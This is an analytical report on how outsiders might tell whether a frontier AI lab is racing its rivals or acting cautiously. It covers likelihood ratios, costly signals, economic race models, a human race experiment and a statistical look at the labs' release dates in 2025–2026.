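# Observable indicators that distinguish a racing AI lab from a cautious one

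## What is the difference between a racing lab and a cautious one?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. In the United States, the frontier labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, mainly through Google DeepMind; and, slightly behind them, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with these labs but are a few months behind.

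Many leaders of these companies accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could end in catastrophe, yet they are building towards it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) summarises their reasoning as the claim that they cannot stop the development of superintelligence but can race more safely than their competitors. He calls this an excuse. Whether it is one depends on what a lab does when safety requires sacrifices, and outsiders can observe at least some of that.

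### From training to release

A lab starts with pretraining, in which a very large number of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) until it predicts text and other data well. Further training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. In pre-deployment tests, run before the model goes into use, staff check how capable it is, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it behaves as its makers intended, which the field calls alignment.

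Selling the model takes further work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists some of it in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*: filters against dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure hosting with outside cloud companies, legal and press work, and extra training in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as making slides. Patel notes that all of this takes effort away from building the next model.

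A lab doesn't have to wait for any of it before using the model itself. Internal deployment, meaning use by the lab's own staff and systems, often begins before the public can try the model, if the public ever can. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

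Most internal use is more routine, such as writing code and running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this has raised the amount of code per engineer per quarter to eight times its 2021–2025 level. The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. But a lab can already speed up considerably through internal use without releasing anything.

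### Racing, caution and pacing

A racing lab lets its rivals' progress set its pace, even when that means accepting less safety than the lab itself thinks right. A cautious lab, as this report uses the term, also builds frontier models, but it does so to make the field safer and is willing to give up its competitive position when the risk calls for it.

A racing lab and a cautious one differ in what they would do when safety conflicts with their competitive position. When there is no conflict, they are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model is ready to sell, the lab's own safety staff want two more months with it, and a competitor announces that it will release something better next week. A cautious lab would take the two months and lose customers, while a racing lab would release the model without waiting, perhaps with regret.

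In that example, whether a lab is racing depends on its own judgement of what is safe. By this definition, a company that sincerely thinks the dangers are trivial and releases models as fast as it can build them is not racing, though it may be badly wrong and very dangerous.

A lab can also race out of good intentions. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, describes how this happens in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). If you think your company is likelier than its competitors to do good, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating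 it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. This is one former employee's view, but it shows why a lab's sincerity doesn't settle whether it is racing.

Labs also face competitive pressure whatever their motives, so a lab may race even if it dislikes doing so. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

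Speed alone does not distinguish a racing lab from a cautious one, because a cautious lab might move just as fast at first to build a lead it can use later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thinks this is roughly Anthropic's plan, which is to reach the most capable AI it believes it can control as fast as possible, then pause and use up the lead on alignment research. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because the lead may be less than a month.

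Slowness is just as ambiguous, since a lab can be slow because it lacks talent or chips. When Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta might shift computing power from research to serving customers, some people took it as a sign of restraint. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that a cynic might conclude that Meta was already better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

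A cautious lab might want pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the term prominent with his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his definition, companies continue training and technical progress but take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this (Amodei, 2026). Amodei adds that progress "will still seem fast", so a visibly quick lab could be pacing by his definition.

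Leicht defines pacing more loosely, as choosing how fast development proceeds. He sorts the possible methods into limits on inputs (such as computing power), safety standards that a lab must meet before going further, and caps on how much progress it may make at a time. He also complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, so a lab's endorsement of it doesn't show that the lab has committed to any particular sacrifice.

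### The Race to the Top

Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for being at the frontier for safety's sake in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices: how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. From this he derives what he calls the Race to the Top. A company that builds carefully can publish its safety techniques for others to adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to follow similar practices. Its published risk analyses help society oversee the industry. If all this works, the company makes everyone's models less risky than they would be without it.

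The mechanism Amodei describes in most detail is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in adopting it. The evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he doesn't name a specific practice. Still, even CA23, who rejects the overall strategy, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

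Amodei denies that "Race to the Top" means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says the aim is to show that responsible practice is possible and let market-like forces spread it. Many of his critics seize on his admission that this works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly, but maintains that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He regards stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

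That last promise separates a lab that takes part for safety reasons from one that is racing but behaves well. By Amodei's account, the situation the promise covers has not arisen.

### Running both races

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a "race to the top" on safety, and that this draws its rivals into both races. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how good the safety standards at the "top" are. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can become very small. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, and on that view slightly better safety practice across the industry does not make up for a faster approach to something nobody can control.

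Mowshowitz has some support from inside Anthropic. Axios quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, as saying in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

The other half of the objection is that a lab might be able to pull others upward from second place, which would keep much of the benefit with less acceleration. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, only less powerfully. A month earlier, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he had written that the forces involved are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Calvin had also criticized Anthropic for a comment that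 "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. The objection's strength depends on how much influence a lab would lose by dropping to second, and neither man offers a measurement. A lab that estimates this loss as very high will count nearly every decision to stay ahead as a safety decision, which is the slide Zarkesh describes.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is an AI race. Their paper, *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), mainly addresses competition between the United States and China, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies. They argue that a race has a finish line and see none in AI. Knowledge also spreads between competitors. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but releasing it in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning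 model of its own. The leader therefore speeds up its pursuers, a point closely related to Amodei's admission. Each side also sees the other's investment as proof that the race is on, so believing in a race helps to create one.

If they are right, being first is worth less than the labs suppose, which weakens both the commercial and the safety case for staying ahead. The obvious exception is recursive self-improvement, which might let a small lead grow into a permanent one. Writing in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson doubted this would happen because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. By September, Amodei reported that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The exception now seems more likely than it did in May, though faster progress does not necessarily give any lab a permanent lead.

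The dispute over whether the race has a finish line matters less than it might seem for judging a lab's conduct, because a company that believes there is one will cut corners to reach it either way.

### Why statements do not settle it

Both kinds of lab train very large models because being at the frontier requires it. Both publish safety research, which helps with recruitment and reputation as well as safety. By late 2026, they had also come to sound very similar.

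On November 30, 2026, Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development and disclosed that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the same call but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei likewise supports pacing but refuses to stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that racing forward at all costs seems absurd. In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Yet when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September,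 he said of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

The blogger rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, recommends ignoring what lab executives say, because they signed a warning about AI risk in 2023 and then sped up. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more willing to believe that Amodei is concerned, but thinks his commercial ambitions matter more to him, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also observes that whether readers see Amodei's essay as responsible leadership or salesmanship will depend on whether they already trust him.

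Lists of a lab's actions can also be inconclusive. Calvin's case against Anthropic included $500 billion in computing deals and a team designing its own chips. Amodei answered with commercially costly acts, such as supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and dismissed the deals and the chips as ordinary business. He is probably right about that, and since a racing lab and a cautious one would both do these things, they are weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

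A useful indicator is conduct that outsiders can observe or audit and that bears on whether a lab is racing. The main candidates are when a lab releases its models relative to its rivals, how thoroughly it tests them first, how much computing power it gives to safety, and how large a jump in ability it makes at a time. Others are whether it has ever declined to release or train a model, how it uses unreleased models internally, and whether it follows its written safety rules when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

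## What makes a piece of conduct good evidence of racing?

An act is evidence about whether a lab is racing only if racing labs and cautious labs are not equally likely to do it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, here the probability that a cautious lab would do the act divided by the probability that a racing lab would. A ratio of 1 means the act is uninformative, even if it is admirable. A ratio above 1 is evidence of caution, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of racing.

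You can apply the ratio by writing your belief that the lab is cautious as odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back into a percentage. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column assumes you start with even odds. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards.

| What the lab does | Cautious labs that would do this | Racing labs that would do this | Likelihood ratio | Belief in caution afterwards |
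|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Publishes no framework | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Makes a costly pause | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Makes no such pause | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 36% |

Publishing a framework is barely evidence of caution, because nearly every lab, racing or cautious, would do it. The pause is considerably stronger evidence of caution, though it still leaves a one-in-three chance that the lab is racing. Failing to publish a framework is much stronger evidence of racing than publishing one is of caution, so a practice that nearly every lab follows can be a useful warning sign when a lab drops it, even if following it doesn't help identify cautious labs.

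Likelihood ratios from separate acts can be multiplied only if the acts are independent once you know whether the lab is racing or cautious. Ten independent acts with the same ratio as the framework would raise the probability that a lab is cautious from 50% to about 63%. In practice, acts are rarely independent. The same policy team may write the framework, sign the pledge and publish the risk report, and an observer who has seen one could have predicted the other two. A long list of a lab's good deeds is therefore usually weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would suggest.

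An observer's conclusion also depends on their prior belief about the lab. Someone who gives a lab a 10% chance of being cautious should move to about 18% after the costly pause, and someone who starts at 90% should move to about 95%. Both have updated correctly but still disagree, which is roughly what Karpf noticed about readers of Amodei's essay. Only conduct with a much higher likelihood ratio would bring their estimates close to each other.

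Nobody has measured these probabilities for real labs. There are only a handful of frontier companies, and there is no record of which ones were racing. The ratio has to come from judgement about what each kind of lab would do, which research on signaling and technology races can inform.

### Costly signals

In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if they back down or fail to deliver. The idea comes largely from international relations, where governments try to judge whether a rival means what it says. CSET applies it to AI, including to private companies, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

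A lab ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs when it pays upfront, for example by building expensive testing facilities. Installment costs fall due over time, as with ongoing verification of how a lab uses its chips. Reducible costs also come upfront, but the lab can earn them back depending on what it does later; CSET's example is investment in models that are easier to interpret. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested all four in experiments and found that each could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

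However, an act separates the two kinds of lab only if it is much harder for one kind than for the other, so a high price is not enough. A rich lab that is racing might willingly spend a billion dollars on a testing center if that helped it recruit researchers and reassure customers. It would be far more reluctant to give up its position in the race. Accepting a two-month delay at the wrong moment may therefore reveal more about a lab than spending much more money than the delay would cost.

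*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two further problems, both of which also apply to companies. One is that an aggressive actor may gain far more later than it gives up by behaving well now. It can behave well until it has a decisive advantage, then go back on its word. A lab that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars could rationally accept years of expensive good conduct first.

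The other problem is that actors change. Most signaling theory assumes that the sender's character stays fixed, but executives leave, and those who remain may come to want different things. Zarkesh describes such a shift at Anthropic. If that account is right, a sacrifice Anthropic made in its early years is only modest evidence about the company today.

Missing signals also need careful interpretation. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signaling theory to AI companies, points out that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices when their competitors don't adopt them. The table therefore gives a cautious lab only a 60% chance of ever making a costly pause.

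### Four tests for an indicator

Since nobody can measure the ratio directly, it helps to ask, for each indicator, how much the lab gives up by acting that way, what else could explain the conduct, how easily a racing lab could fake it, and whether outsiders can check it.

A lab's sacrifices should be measured by what a racing lab values most, which is time, customers, and the ability to build the next model. Some acts that look like large sacrifices give up little of these. A lab that withholds a model from the public loses revenue, but it may hardly fall behind its rivals if its own researchers keep using the model.

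Conduct is most often weak evidence because it has other explanations. For example, a lab may be careful only because a regulator is watching. Calls for regulation are also weak evidence of caution, even though they sound like restraint. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who has modeled the AI race with two colleagues, says in a research summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that companies may back industry-wide rules because shared constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company with no concern for the public could want that relief as much as a conscientious one.

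The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar problem. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. Because every major American lab signed, the signature can't distinguish one from another, though whether a lab keeps to the accord when doing so hurts it might.

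A racing lab fakes an indicator when it appears cautious without giving anything up. If it isn't ready to start a training run, it can announce that it is delaying the run for safety. It can also write a safety framework so vague that no foreseeable model will breach it. It would have more trouble faking the loss of a major customer to a competitor during a delay.

Checking matters because outsiders otherwise have only the lab's claim. In the invented example, 60% of cautious labs and 30% of racing labs would pause. Suppose that one in five of the racing labs that never paused would say they had. Then 44% of racing labs would claim a pause, and the ratio of the cautious rate to the racing rate would drop from 2 to about 1.4. An observer who started at even odds would put the probability that the lab is cautious at 58% instead of 67%. An outside auditor could restore much of the difference.

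A published framework is easy to check because anyone can read it, but it does badly on the other three tests. A pause has nearly the opposite results. A lab can give up a great deal by pausing, but outsiders may struggle to confirm that the pause happened or why.

### What a self-interested lab would do

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires estimating how likely a racing lab is to behave in a given way. Economists and others have built models of AI races that can inform this estimate by showing what a competitor would do if it cared mainly about winning or profit. In these models, such competitors show a surprising amount of caution.

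The oldest of these models, and still the easiest to follow, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI succeeds equals its safety level. If the AI doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster.

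A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is

safety of the winner = lead over the second team ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. The reason lies in what the second team could gain by overtaking. Say the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which makes the leader's safety level 0.6. To get past the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and so would have at most a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. Were the leader any more careful than 0.6, the second team would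 do better to cut corners and pass it.

The formula shows why outsiders have trouble inferring motives from conduct. A safety level of 0.6 could come from a team with a lead of 0.3 and moderate enmity, or from one with a lead of 0.6 that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Only someone who knows the size of the lead can tell which team cares more about winning.

More rivals generally increase the chance of disaster. In a model where the maximum capability and enmity are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each will choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

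More information also tends to raise the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When those two teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risk. However, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Making everyone's capability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity is low and capability matters little. But in this model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than either of those levels of information.

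*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. A lab's safety budget therefore depends partly on how many firms are competing.

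They also find that above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the Harris School of Public Policy summary, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. An executive can therefore sincerely believe that AI may end in catastrophe and still race.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh consider two rival firms, each of which pushes ahead until it chooses to stop for good. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits. If the danger is small compared with the profits from going on, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

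The paper opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Both may be sincere, but the firms in the paper's model, which care only about profit, would want the same thing at high risk. A racing lab and a cautious one could therefore both offer to pause if everyone else does.

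Even then, the firms may not manage to stop. If news that a rival has stopped arrives late, each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first. Neither may ever stop if the delays are long enough, or if each strongly suspects that its rival never will. So a lab that refuses to stop first may simply distrust its competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh's September model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to the current debate about pacing because its firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research in the model advances at a steady rate, and the world is dangerous only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. They compare two patterns of play. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, a firm that is behind advances at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait. Once the two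 are level, they hold back together as long as they are not too far ahead of safety research.

When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own behavior, but pacing, or lasting restraint, is not. When risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. At levels in between, both are equilibria. In one example from this middle range, the leader slows down and lets its rival draw level, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. The slowdown would have paid off if the rival had been willing to pace after catching up. The same firm facing the same danger may therefore race or hold back depending on what it expects its rival to do.

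Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. When firms can see only each other's deployed models, one can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because teams in their 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot reward a rival's restraint. Here, firms watch each other over time, so the threat of a renewed race can deter both from speeding up.

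Gan tries to estimate the effect of competition among three labs, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. In this estimate, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

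Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore doesn't independently estimate how fast labs are going or how dangerous that is. It is more useful for understanding their incentives. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, and most of the extra speed in the main scenario comes from the contest for the prize. Labs can also race with a large safety budget. Requiring every lab to give 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54% if they are still free to race.

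The models differ on how much one lab can achieve alone. According to the Harris School summary, if one company could commit convincingly to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them might benefit. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. A pause by one lab is better evidence of caution if it mostly lets competitors catch up, because the lab then loses some of its advantage. If restraint reliably slows competitors, even a selfish lab has a reason to try it.

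### A race with human players

These models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more that round. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

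Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

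Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would play Unsafe. The course of the race did seem to matter, but these findings are exploratory and do not establish cause.

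The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds rose by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.4, depending on the statistical model, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65% to 70%. Another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, found a smaller effect, a factor of about 1.3, that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the larger effect may therefore reflect pairs in which both people tended to play the same way.

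Fernández Domingos and Han also found that participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the model left out the participant's first-round choice. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with slightly more Unsafe play at bigger leads.

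The game's rules also make the headline finding more likely. Only a winner or tied winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe. In a real AI catastrophe, the labs that were behind would suffer along with everyone else. The experiment is modest evidence that people take more risks when they are behind, and somewhat better evidence that they copy a rival's risk-taking.

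In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models and found that models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to an opponent's moves or to falling behind. A lab's average level of care may likewise hide whether it becomes less careful when a rival moves, which matters most here.

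### Allowing for a lab's position

A lab's position in the race is a confounder because it affects the lab's behavior whatever its motives. It can make a racing lab look cautious or a cautious one look reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, even a team determined to win is more careful about safety when its lead is bigger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader may pause while the follower works at full speed, though both want only profit. The experiment also provides weak evidence that position affects behavior.

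A leader's caution is therefore weaker evidence than the same caution from a lab that is behind. To illustrate with more invented numbers, suppose that 70% of cautious labs would make a certain pause while leading, and so would 50% of racing labs, because their lead gives them time to spare. The ratio is 1.4, so an observer who started at even odds would now think the lab 58% likely to be cautious. If the labs were behind, and 40% of cautious ones but only 10% of racing ones would make the same pause, the ratio would be 4 and the observer would move to 80%. Anthropic's announced six-week delay to its next pretraining run would be stronger evidence of caution if OpenAI were level with it than if Anthropic were months ahead.

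Being behind makes a lab's restraint better evidence of caution only if the lab could still catch up. A company with no realistic prospect of catching up loses little by pausing. Restraint is most informative when a lab is close behind the leader or level with it, and a few weeks might decide who is ahead.

Haste is weak evidence of racing when a lab is behind, because the follower hurries even in the equilibrium where both firms end up holding back. It is stronger evidence when a lab has a comfortable lead, says the danger is grave, and still cuts its testing short. The remaining innocent explanation is that the lab doubts its lead is real, which is possible when rivals keep their best models to themselves.

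*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and can choose whether to report it publicly. The report helps defenders prepare, but a rival can infer from it how far the lab has got and may speed up its own research. An advanced lab has more to lose from this, so in the model advanced labs stay silent more often. If that is right, a leading lab's silence is poor evidence that it is racing, and a leading lab that publishes a warning gives up more than a lagging lab that does the same.

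One way to reduce the problem is to compare a lab's conduct before and after its competitive position changes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that badly wants to win becomes less safe whenever its lead shrinks, while a team that cares little who wins stays fully safe until its rival has almost caught up. For a real lab, this means checking whether it still devotes as much time to testing and as much computing power to safety after a competitor has caught up.

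## Does the lab time its releases to its rivals'?

Release dates are the easiest indicator to check because every launch is public. If competitors set a lab's pace, the lab might launch within hours or days of a rival, bring a planned date forward after a rival's announcement, or release new versions at shorter intervals when it falls behind.

A lab can time its releases to its rivals' without making them less safe. If it has finished testing a model and is waiting for a good week to announce it, launching on the same morning as a competitor is just marketing, but if it drops two weeks of planned testing to make that morning, it is racing. The two launches look identical from outside, so a date is weak evidence unless something else reveals what the lab gave up to meet it.

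### A year of launches

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and developer *Changelog* (2026). The rest come from news reports. For Google, xAI and Meta, the table includes only launches relevant to the comparisons that follow, so it doesn't show how often those three companies release models.

Both leading labs sell several models at once. Anthropic's most capable models are Mythos and Fable, and Fable is the version for general use. Its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are cheaper. OpenAI's most capable model is Astra, followed by Sol, Terra and Luna.

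| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, xAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | GPT-5.1 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| Dec 11 | | GPT-5.2 | |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | |
| Feb 17 | Sonnet 4.6 | | |
| Mar 5 | | GPT-5.4 | |
| Mar 17 | | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | |
| Early Apr | Mythos Preview (limited) | | |
| Apr 16 | Opus 4.7 | | |
| Apr 23 | | GPT-5.5 | |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | | |
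| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | | |
| June 26 | | GPT-5.6 (limited preview) | |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | | |
| July 9 | | GPT-5.6 (public) | xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, same week |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | | |
| Sept 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | | |
| Sept 3 | | GPT-6 Astra (phased) | |
| Sept 22 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| Sept 28 | Sonnet 5.5 | | |
| Sept 29 | | GPT-6.1 Sol | |
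| Oct 7 | Haiku 5.5 | | |
| Oct 26 | | GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| Mid-Nov | Fable 5.2 | | |
| Nov 17 | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |

The date for Fable 5.2 is an inference. Anthropic's notes, which run to November 12, don't list it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its new model with Fable 5.2 on November 17.

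Even an exact release date can be ambiguous, because labs often launch models in stages. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, but developers couldn't build their own software on it until February 24. A lab that wants to match a rival's date can announce a model that day and give most customers access later.

### How many coincidences to expect

Suppose two labs have *m* and *n* release days a year, spread evenly and chosen independently. The expected number of shared dates is

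*m* × *n* ÷ 365.

If two labs each release on 12 days a year and ignore each other's schedules, they will launch on the same day about 0.4 times a year on average (144 ÷ 365), and at least once in about one year out of three. Counting launches up to two days apart widens the window from one day to five and raises the average to about 2 pairs a year. A single coincidence is therefore weak evidence that one lab timed its release to the other's.

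From November 24, 2025 to November 17, 2026, Anthropic had 12 launches with exact dates and OpenAI had 11, excluding limited previews. Both labs launched on February 5 and September 22, while the formula predicts about 0.4 shared dates. Four pairs of launches, one from each lab, were within two days of each other, including those two, compared with the 1.8 predicted. At least two shared dates would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and at least four close pairs about 11% of the time.

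Shared preferences for certain days of the week could explain this overlap. All 23 launches fell on weekdays, 18 of them on a Tuesday or Thursday, and launches coincide more often when companies favor the same days. Allowing for this raises the expected numbers to about 0.8 and 2.2, and the probability of a year at least this crowded is then roughly one in six by either measure.

The result also depends on what counts as a launch. OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab on October 7, the same day Anthropic released Haiku 5.5. The table leaves this out because OpenAI's work and coding products had already offered GPT-6 Sol and Luna for two weeks. Including it would bring the number of shared dates to three, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, even allowing for the labs' favorite release days.

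If OpenAI were timing its launches to answer Anthropic's, OpenAI's should tend to come second. Five pairs of launches were between one and seven days apart, and Anthropic went first in four of them. If the order were random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur three times in eight. With so few launches, though, a lab could time several a year to a rival's without the count differing noticeably from chance.

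### The February and July clusters

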